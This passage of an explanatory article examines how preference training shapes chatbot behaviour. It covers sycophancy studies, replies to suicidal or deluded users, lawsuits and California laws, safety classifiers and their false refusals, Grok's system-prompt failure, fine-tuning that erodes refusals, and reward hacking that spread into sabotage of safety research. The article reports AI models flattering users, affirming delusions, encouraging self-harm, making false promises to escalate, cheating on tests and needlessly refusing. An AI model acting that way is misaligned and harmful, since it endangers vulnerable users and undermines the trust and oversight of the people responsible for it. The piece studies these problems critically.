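Participants in the Science study rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones and were about 13% more willing to use the flattering chatbot again. A company that trains on such ratings, or chooses between versions by how often people return, will tend to select a chatbot that leaves users less willing to apologise. Users give these ratings while they still feel vindicated, so the training data doesn't include later consequences, such as a sister who stops calling.

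Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem and want regulators to consider requiring tests for sycophancy before release. Their evidence for a commercial incentive is good, but it compares flattery with disapproval, which most people would rather not hear. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary amount of flattery with a larger one. People rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again.

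Together, the two experiments suggest that the most popular chatbot would be moderately flattering. A company that follows its users' preferences would have no reason to keep making its product more flattering, but little reason to make it as frank as a disinterested stranger. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that existing models may already be close to the level of flattery users like best.

Other commercial pressures work against flattery. Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to keep using GPT-5.2 than the older GPT-4o, a much larger difference than any that flattery made. A developer can therefore gain more by building a better model than by making it flatter users. A business that uses a chatbot to check contracts loses money if the chatbot approves a bad one. OpenAI also had to publicly withdraw the GPT-4o update within days of releasing it. These pressures are strongest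 when flattery is blatant or leads to costly mistakes, and weak when a flattering reply sounds balanced and the user loses a friend as a result.

### Whether newer models flatter less

After the *Science* study came out, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. The models in that study are now old, but *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) provides more recent evidence. Queen and Zou repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

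Of 11 findings about sycophancy and deception, six had expired. One of these was the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it, although some individual models can still show an effect after the finding has expired overall. But the tendency to give praise that follows the user's preference was stronger than in the original research, making it one of only three findings out of 50 that had strengthened.

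Conlon and Schwardmann also found little sign that advice had improved. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more reasons in favour of the user's leaning than against it. Among models released since 2024, the imbalance had grown slightly, but the trend was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

This is probably because developers have made more progress where there is a right answer. A stronger model is more confident in its factual answers, so the reasoning of Shapira and colleagues implies that a reward for agreement should affect it less. Developers can also check factual answers automatically and reward the model for sticking to correct ones. No program can check whether a poem deserves praise or whether the user should apologise, so the reward still depends on the judgement of a person or an AI model.

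An informal test of ChatGPT in TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* illustrates the agreement that remains. When the writer said that social media had made people happier, ChatGPT partly agreed. When the writer said in a new conversation that it had made people lonelier, ChatGPT answered "Broadly, yes". Both replies added qualifications, and one pair of prompts proves very little. The second claim may also be better supported. But a user who saw only one reply could not have known that ChatGPT would also have agreed to some extent with the other opinion.

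RLHF can reduce flattery as well as increase it, because it trains a chatbot towards whatever raters prefer. One aim of OpenAI's Project Lily, in which contractors rate real conversations, is to reduce flattery. If raters mark flattery down enough that correction gets a reward 0.5 higher than agreement, a starting agreement rate of 40% falls to 29% at β = 1 and to 8% at β = 0.25. Training can also exaggerate raters' dislike of flattery, and a chatbot trained to avoid pleasing people may discourage a user whose plan is good. That may be why Claude Sonnet 5 became slightly more discouraging as it became less sycophantic.

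## Conversations with people in distress

Most raters have rarely had to judge replies to someone who tells a chatbot that there is no point in going on. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. At that rate, InstructGPT's contractors would have seen about 16 such prompts among the 33,000 used for comparisons. They were also not clinicians, and the reply that sounds kindest is not always the safest.

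### Training for a rare situation

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company tried to fill this gap. The work covered suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania (in which people may lose touch with reality or become dangerously elated), and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI defined the possible harms and began measuring them, then asked outside experts to check its definitions. It then changed the model's post-training and the product, and measured the harms again.

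The process depends on written guides that OpenAI calls taxonomies. They describe the features of a sensitive conversation and good and bad replies to it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. In the good reply, the chatbot takes the fear seriously but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a doctor, a friend or a crisis line.

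More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI. Some wrote ideal replies and some rated the safety of replies from different models, much as InstructGPT's contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked replies. OpenAI does not say how much of this material it used for training and how much for testing.

| Area | Weekly users showing signs | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Automated score, August 2025 GPT-5 | Automated score, updated GPT-5 |
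|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% | 97% |

The 0.15% figure for suicide covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's chief executive as saying that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. 0.15% of those users is about 1.2 million people a week.

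Even a small error rate can distort estimates of such rare events. Suppose 500 in a million messages show signs of suicidal thinking, and a detector catches 450 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so over two thirds of its flags will be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

### How much the scores prove

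The automated scores are the share of replies that followed OpenAI's taxonomies in tests of more than 1,000 conversations for each area. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so a score of 91% does not mean 9% of suicidal users get a bad reply. The clinicians' results look more modest, but they compare the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated scores compare it with the August version of GPT-5. The new model may do especially well on the automated tests because OpenAI trained it to follow the same taxonomies.

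Clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgements about whether a reply was desirable, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors agreed on ordinary requests. Experts also disagree about what to say to someone in crisis, so using better-qualified raters doesn't settle whose preferences a model should learn.

OpenAI also estimates that, in real use, replies that fell short of the standards in its taxonomies became 65% less common in conversations involving suicide and in those involving psychosis, and about 80% less common in those involving emotional reliance. These declines cannot be attributed to training alone, because around the same time OpenAI expanded access to crisis lines, added reminders to take breaks and began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models.

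The low starting scores are the most useful results for judging RLHF. The August version of GPT-5 had already received OpenAI's usual post-training, yet it followed the psychosis guidelines only 27% of the time. It scored much higher on suicide, which OpenAI had worked on for longer. The model had apparently not learned how to answer a person with delusions from general preference training, but it learned quickly once it was trained specifically for this. The tests differ in difficulty, though, and OpenAI may have chosen some conversations because earlier models failed on them, which would exaggerate the improvement.

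None of these figures measures what happened to the users. Users can ignore a reply that follows the policy perfectly, and OpenAI has not reported whether more people called a helpline or felt better the next day.

### Independent tests with simulated users

Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT through its website, as ordinary people use it. Research assistants pasted in messages from a simulated user and graded each reply. The conversations began with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or psychosis, or pseudoscientific ideas, and ran for 20 rounds. After weighting by severity, the researchers found about three times as much harmful behaviour in GPT-4o as in GPT-5. This behaviour included reinforcing a delusion or raising the emotional stakes. GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply and seldom pushed back.

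GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth round and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more often towards the end. GPT-5's pattern makes more sense if the user is getting worse. Its replies could still be oddly detached from events. One simulated user said they had called a crisis line, then that they were in an ambulance, and then that they were in hospital, all while typing to ChatGPT, and the chatbot went along with it.

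The researchers also tested both models through the programming interface, which most studies use because it is cheaper. GPT-4o suggested help 40 times as often on the website as through the programming interface. Through the programming interface, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August 2025, and roughly the reverse in October. OpenAI was updating GPT-5 for sensitive conversations during those weeks, which may explain the change. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each model and interface, and the two human graders agreed only moderately.

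*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) covers more models. An AI model played users with five kinds of psychological vulnerability in 810 conversations with nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta. Each conversation stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if the AI model running the test judged that the chatbot had made a clinically relevant safety failure. The median length was eight rounds, so at least half of the conversations stopped early for this reason. The simulated users were designed to find weaknesses, so real users would probably see fewer failures.

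### Real conversations that went wrong

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings in 66% of these cases, but discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56%. They encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

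These people were chosen because something had gone wrong, so the percentages don't apply to the average user. The percentages also cannot prove that the chatbot caused the harm, because a person who is already becoming ill may talk to a chatbot more. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that "AI psychosis", the popular name for such cases, is not a recognised diagnosis and that nobody has yet established a causal link.

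*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models would have done better by replaying parts of 18 people's conversations. Each model received the real exchange up to a certain message and wrote the next reply, which an AI judge scored. GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious, in 50% of scored replies, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63% of the relevant replies, compared with 25% in the original conversations.

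Progress has been uneven, however. GPT-4o did worse on delusions than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32%. Among the Claude models tested, Opus 4.7 expressed personal attachment to the user about twice as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

An important weakness of the replay method is that a new model has to continue a conversation that another chatbot has already steered into delusion, when the new model might have objected at the start. But the test also leaves out features, such as memory of earlier chats, that could make a real conversation worse. OpenAI partly funded the research.

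### When the user refuses help

Most tests check whether a chatbot suggests help, but people in crisis often decline it. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then declined every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you".

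Every chatbot suggested help at first, and in 99.7% of conversations it did so in its first reply. They differed widely in how long they continued after being refused. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash was still suggesting help after 9.94 refusals and Claude Opus 5.5 after 0.01, so Claude almost always stopped at the first refusal. In all five cases where the researchers tested two versions of the same chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner. For the two OpenAI models among them, the number of refusals after which they still suggested help fell by about half.

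A model can stop making referrals and still pay attention to the danger. The Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its advice, but once the user changed the subject, it asked about safety in fewer than 1% of its replies. GPT-5.6 Luna continued giving advice through eight refusals on average and asked about safety in 91% of its replies after the user changed the subject.

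Suicide prevention courses for the general public teach people to find out what is stopping someone from getting help and to help them get past it. Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help after the person had refused it, only 2% asked about such obstacles.

Nepal and colleagues do not know why newer versions persist less, or how persistent a chatbot should be. Preference training could be one cause. A rater who sees the same helpline number for the fifth time may prefer a reply that engages with what the user is saying. Each such choice can be reasonable, even if together they train the model to drop the subject after one refusal. The experiment used identical scripted refusals and left out the extra safeguards of consumer apps, so real users of the same models might get different replies.

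### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards worked in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). *DelusionEval* measured this effect by adding earlier messages from the same conversation to the model's input. With 350 more messages, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases where the user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%.

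One likely reason is that a chatbot still predicts text from everything that came before, so after 200 affectionate and agreeable replies, the most natural continuation is another one. But imitation of earlier replies doesn't explain everything. When Moore and colleagues controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved the same way, each extra 100 messages still raised delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4.

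Training probably includes few examples of these situations. A rater can compare two replies to a single question in a minute or two, but has to read the whole conversation first when the replies come at the end of 350 messages. A developer with a fixed budget will get far fewer comparisons from long conversations, and the reward model will have less to learn from.

Long conversations also give a chatbot more chances to fail. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its latest models maintained over 95% reliability in a new set of difficult long conversations, but it did not say whether this figure measured single replies or whole conversations. If each risky reply has a 5% chance of being bad, and the failures are independent, a conversation with 20 such replies has a 64% chance of containing at least one bad reply.

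Finally, the warning signs may be spread over many messages. A question that would be harmless from most people can be a warning sign from someone who expressed despair an hour earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training the model to connect such signs. It also introduces "safety summaries", which are short notes that a separate model writes about serious warning signs so that ChatGPT can take them into account in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

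In OpenAI's own tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of safe replies rose by 50%. In tests across separate conversations, it rose by 39% for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. These are relative gains reported without starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained mistakes. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT wary of someone asking an innocent question.

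### Emotional reliance

A lonely person may come to prefer the chatbot to other people. OpenAI considers this a problem when the attachment comes at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. In its example of a good reply, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The chatbot thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

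Ordinary preference ratings may reward a chatbot for encouraging attachment. Someone who is in love with a chatbot will probably rate a declaration of love above a suggestion to phone a friend. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This doesn't show that romantic messages prolong conversations, since people who are already attached would talk for longer anyway. But companies with a commercial incentive to flatter users may also have one to encourage attachment.

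In the refusal experiment, the chatbots that stopped suggesting outside help soonest also presented themselves most often as the user's support. In one conversation, the simulated user said they would rather keep talking, and Claude Opus 5 answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." Many people would find this comforting, and a rater comparing single replies might well choose it. Suicide prevention courses, however, teach volunteers to connect the person with other help instead of becoming their main support.

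Developers can reduce this behaviour. In *DelusionEval*, expressions of attachment and similar relationship-building appeared in 7% of the relevant replies from GPT-5.4 mini and 53% of those from a version of xAI's Grok 4.20.

### People whom chatbots help

Many people turn to chatbots because they cannot get or afford other help, or find it easier to confide in a machine. In one representative survey cited by Moore and colleagues, 24% of US adults said they had used chatbots for mental health. A chatbot that ended every such conversation with a phone number would fail many people who are sad or anxious but in no danger. Talking about suicidal thoughts can also help patients if the listener handles it well.

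The best evidence of benefit that the paper cites is a randomized trial of US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Those who used a generative AI chatbot had significantly fewer symptoms than those on a waiting list. Waiting is the real alternative for many people, but the trial does not show that the chatbot was as good as a therapist. The paper discusses the trial as a test of therapy chatbots, so the result may not apply to a general assistant.

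In other studies, people rated chatbots' replies as more empathetic than therapists', and clinical psychologists found them about as empathetic as replies from Reddit users. Preference training is good at producing text that readers find warm, so these results are unsurprising. They are weaker evidence of benefit than the trial, which measured symptoms.

### What the lawsuits allege and what courts have decided

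Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his most destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

In an earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleged that his conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters, led to his suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let much of the case go ahead. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the court treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design, and was not prepared to hold that its output was speech protected by the Constitution.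 At that stage a court decides only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim.

In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs blame what they call ChatGPT's "sycophantic design", missing safety features and a rushed release. In its filings, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a service, which matters because the strictest liability rules apply to products. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court.

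A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. In another procedural ruling, a judge allowed the case in April 2026 to continue alongside a state lawsuit on behalf of his mother's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

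Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on October 14, each in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the states' main charge as making unfounded safety claims. The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. Private plaintiffs filed five more suits that week, including one concerning Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father and other families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on December 1, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

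None of the rulings described here decides whether a chatbot caused a death. A trial would have to consider the particular model, the conversation and the rest of the person's life. Many of the claims are about GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from its consumer app on February 13, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, so better scores for newer models don't rebut them. The cases could still produce evidence that outside researchers have been unable to get about how OpenAI trained the model and which safeguards it considered.

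### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social or emotional needs and sustain a relationship over time, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must make certain disclosures to users and have a protocol for suicide and self-harm. From 2027 they must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026).

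On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It replaces SB 243's rules for users known to be minors with much stricter ones. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* lists the main duties, including a risk assessment before a new or substantially changed chatbot becomes available and a crisis protocol for children. The default settings for children must limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, turn off notifications and, in most cases, prevent lasting memory of past conversations. Operators must either check ages or give every user these protections. According to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*, the law is the first in the United States to require independent child safety audits, and OpenAI supports it.

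The refusal experiment suggests that a duty to refer people to crisis services will change little by itself, since all 17 chatbots already did so when the user first disclosed suicidal thoughts. Nepal and colleagues note that current laws do not specify what should happen after the person declines a referral. The time limits in Adam's Law may matter more, because they shorten the conversations in which safeguards are weakest. They protect only children unless an operator applies them to everyone, and most of the 19 people in the chat-log study who gave no age could have been adults. The four who gave their ages were between 30 and 55.

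## What other safeguards contribute, and how far the training reaches

The time limits in Adam's Law protect a child without changing how the chatbot writes. Other safeguards also work alongside RLHF, so when a user gets a civil and sensible reply, human feedback deserves only part of the credit. A commercial chatbot may have all of these layers:

| Layer | What it does | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
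| Filtered training data | Keeps abusive or dangerous text away from the base model | Harm that comes from ordinary text |
| Supervised examples | Show the model what a good answer or refusal looks like | Faults that the examples never contain |
| Preference training | Makes replies that raters dislike less common | Faults that raters cannot see, and rare situations |
| System prompt | Sets the tone and rules for one product | Mistakes in the instructions themselves |
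| Safety classifiers | Block or flag prohibited content | Harm that no single message reveals |
| Routing | Sends sensitive conversations to a more careful model | Conversations that don't look sensitive |
| Age checks | Give children stricter settings | Vulnerable adults, and children who pass as adults |

Users see only the combined effect of a chatbot's training and its other safeguards. Measuring one safeguard's contribution requires testing the same chatbot with and without it, which is easiest for classifiers and system prompts.

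### Choosing what the model reads

Filtering may leave a model poor at recognising hate speech, because it has never read any. Touvron and colleagues left toxic text in Llama 2's original training data partly for this reason. Filtering also does little about most everyday harms, such as a wrong dose of paracetamol or praise for a bad business plan, because they don't come from the kind of text a filter removes.

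Developers can also add documents instead of removing them, in a stage between the base model's training and post-training called midtraining. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI tested this with documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. The documents about bad behaviour made the model worse on tests that resembled them, but the effect tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. On more realistic tests of chat and agents, the kind of document the model was trained on made no substantial difference.

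*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports more success from training on documents about a model's spec, the written description of how the model should behave. Two models given identical fine-tuning afterwards could end up with different values, depending on which spec the earlier documents described. The method also substantially reduced misbehaviour in agents. Such documents may matter more when they explain the behaviour that later training teaches, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

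### Screening prompts and replies

A safety classifier catches some of what training lets through. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta tested its largest Llama 3 model with and without Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens prompts, replies or both. The table shows the changes for English:

| What the classifier checked | Unsafe replies | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 76% fewer | 95% more |
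| Replies only | 75% fewer | 25% more |
| Both | 86% fewer | 102% more |

Llama 3 had already been through safety training, so these reductions were in addition to any from that training. Checking replies probably caused fewer false refusals because a reply gives the classifier more information. For example, a question about killing a process may look alarming on its own, but the reply makes it clear that the question is about closing a program.

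Earlier rough estimates suggest that, without these checks, about 100 of every 100,000 requests would get an unsafe reply and 50 a needless refusal. Checking only the replies would leave 25 unsafe replies and about 62 needless refusals. Checking the prompts as well would leave 14 unsafe replies and about 100 needless refusals, which is 11 fewer unsafe replies but 38 more needless refusals. These totals combine rates from different models and tests, but they suggest why a developer might check only the replies.

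A classifier's warning is of little use unless it leads to action. In 2025 ChatGPT spent nearly a month encouraging a user named Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, former OpenAI safety researcher Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of these conversations and found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages. This suggests that software could have detected the problem, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI was running those tools on the conversations at the time. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT said it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review, a claim Adler lists among the chatbot's false promises.

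Routing depends on the same kind of detection, since software has to recognise a sensitive conversation before sending it elsewhere. OpenAI's published results on distressed users do not show how much routing added. Age checks depend on who the user is rather than what the conversation contains, so they can trigger stricter settings before anything goes wrong.

### What an instruction can add

System prompts are easy to test because researchers can change the instructions without changing the model. In 2026 researchers at Georgia Tech found that an instruction against excessive agreement reduced the confirmation of delusional beliefs by 73.8% across eight models. For example, a reduction of that size would take a model from confirming such beliefs in 40% of its replies to about 10%.

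After post-training, these models could evidently still withhold agreement, but by default they agreed much more often. A developer can therefore get part of the benefit of better training by changing the instructions. However, a chatbot told to agree less readily may also contradict users who are right.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested another kind of instruction on six models, asking them to assess themselves with explicit guidance on what to look for. This also reduced the confirmation of delusions. The paper shows that a general instruction to be kind is not enough, because in conversations with deluded users, 73% to 81% of the open models' replies that validated the user's feelings also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm.

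Models also seem less likely to step in for safety the longer they have gone along with a deluded user's premise. In 50 matched pairs of conversations, the correlation was -0.44 for deluded users and slightly positive, at 0.26, for users who were distressed but not deluded. Accepting a sad user's account of a bad week is usually harmless, but going along with a delusion can make it harder to help the user later.

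That may be why mid-conversation corrections do not last. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, let models start agreeing with a simulated user and then intervened, for example by telling them to be honest. The models openly disagreed after each intervention, but they were agreeing again within a few turns of the user returning to the original subject. They could criticise the same claims correctly when these were presented on their own, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the agreement.

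Luthra suspects that the model continues the pattern of its own earlier replies but has not tested this explanation. The samples were small, and most of the interventions were tried on a single model. If the explanation is right, an instruction should work better at the start of a conversation than after the chatbot has been agreeing with the user for an hour.

### How new instructions changed Grok

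Instructions can also undo good behaviour. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and echoed extremist posts. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced this to an update late on July 7 that accidentally restored a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, until the next afternoon, although xAI had noticed the replies that morning.

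xAI tested different parts of the instructions to find out which were responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines it identified. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

In a statement quoted in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts*, xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". If xAI's own tests are right, that reasonably describes what set off the episode, but none of the three lines mentions Hitler or asks for extremism. The instruction to reflect a post's tone becomes dangerous when the post is extremist, and a model with more robust training might have refused to follow it that far. Elon Musk, who owns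 xAI, also blamed Grok for being "too compliant to user prompts", a criticism of the model's behaviour as well as its instructions.

It is unclear how much training in politeness Grok had received, so it is also unclear how much of that training the new instructions overrode. InstructGPT had the same weakness in 2022, becoming much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be offensive. A chatbot that has learned to follow instructions well will also follow bad ones unless it is trained not to.

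The system prompt is also the fastest layer to change. OpenAI used it to limit the damage from the flattering GPT-4o update before restoring the old model. The same speed let one faulty update change Grok's behaviour overnight. xAI removed the old code and published Grok's new system prompt, so outsiders can at least check the instructions.

### When a business trains the model further

Many businesses adapt a finished chatbot to their own work by fine-tuning it on examples. This changes the same parameters that safety training adjusted and can weaken the model's refusals, even if every example is harmless.

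Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested this on two small models from Meta and Mistral. They fine-tuned each model separately on two public collections of ordinary questions and answers, using 14,624 examples from each, none about safety. After up to five passes through the data, they gave the models 440 unsafe requests and measured the share the models fulfilled. Fine-tuning substantially increased that share for every combination of model and data.

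They also found that a single test can be misleading. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random numbers involved. After four passes through one of the collections, one version of the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another fulfilled 82%. A business that trained and tested its model only once could easily think that a change had made it safer when the difference was due to chance.

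To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but had the Llama model write the answers, then trained it on those. The damage was much smaller, and with one collection the model was slightly safer after the first pass. The damage therefore seems to depend on how far the new answers differ, in content or format, from what the model would have written, and fine-tuning itself is not the main problem. A business could have the original model write its training examples, but this would limit how much the fine-tuning could teach.

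Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that ordinary harmless data only modestly weakened the refusals of three other small models, but that other harmless data weakened them much more. They conclude that the risk depends on how the training changes the model's existing behaviour as well as on how harmful the examples are. Checking a dataset for offensive or dangerous text is therefore not enough.

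Suppose a travel company fine-tunes an open chatbot on its booking conversations. Its customers will rarely ask for anything dangerous, so the company may never notice that the model has become less careful. If a stranded customer writes that they want to die, the original developer's test results are a poor guide to the chatbot's reply, because the developer tested the model before the company fine-tuned it. Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning developers are unaware of the problem.

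The company should repeat its safety tests after each round of fine-tuning, using both dangerous requests and messages from users in distress. It also needs to read some of the replies, since automated grading can misclassify a fine-tuned model's answers. A separate classifier is useful because fine-tuning the chatbot doesn't change the classifier. If the company only wants a different tone, a system prompt may achieve it without further training.

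### From chat to agents

A chatbot that behaves well in conversation may also have to work as an agent, using tools to carry out a task such as fixing a program. Real models use the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one kind of task affects behaviour on others, but only experiments can show how far. The spread can't be predicted from the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, because there the rewards for one prompt do not affect the replies to another. In that solution, training on questions about cooking would leave answers about programming unchanged.

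Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) found a limit to how far RLHF safety training reaches. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating earned a reward. The model learned to exploit the flawed reward, which is called reward hacking, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. RLHF safety training with standard chat prompts then restored good behaviour in tests that resembled chat, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks.

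This model would therefore have passed a chat test. The researchers found that more varied safety training worked better. It also helped to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. The model still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour no longer spread, perhaps because cheating no longer meant breaking a rule.

In June 2026 OpenAI reported a more encouraging result in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They used a language model to turn these into realistic conversations in 12 areas, including health, law and engineering. In one, a user has 50 minutes to make a fleet of warehouse robots look better for a visiting VIP and wants a plan for updating their software.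 A good reply avoids the update if possible or limits it to a few robots, and explains what risk remains.

The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded replies that showed the traits. They compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The new model scored higher on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, while scores on three were significantly worse. The model also improved on tests of agents, such as one for deception when using tools, although the researchers had not specifically trained it to behave well with tools.

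Even when the added conversations were all about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On a test of whether a model cheats when given impossible programming tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher is better. Jagadeesh and colleagues say this transfer to other subjects surprised them at first.

### Why the two results differ

| | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 |
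|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A model that had learned to cheat | A model without such preparation |
| Added training | Standard chat prompts | Difficult conversations about 15 traits |
| Comparison | Behaviour in chat and in agentic tasks | Models with and without the added training |
| Result | Good in chat, still bad in agentic tasks | Better on most tests, including some of agents |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic was trying to repair a model that had already learned to misbehave, while OpenAI's training ran alongside the usual kind and may have prevented some misbehaviour from developing. OpenAI also measured how much the model improved, not whether it ended up behaving well. Its score of 0.400 on the cheating test is nearly three times the baseline's, but the model still cheated often. So training on conversations could improve an agent's behaviour without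 making it reliable.

OpenAI's conversations were also more demanding than a typical chat prompt, with deadlines, conflicting interests and uncertain facts. But the conversations alone did not produce the improvement. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations when the researchers rewarded the traits, but on none when they kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following.

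This control matters for judging RLHF because raters who pick the more helpful reply reward a chatbot in a similar way. They can teach it to be pleasant without making it more honest when honesty is inconvenient. OpenAI based its rewards on written criteria for each conversation. Human raters could apply such criteria too, so the experiment supports choosing the right things to reward more than it supports replacing human raters.

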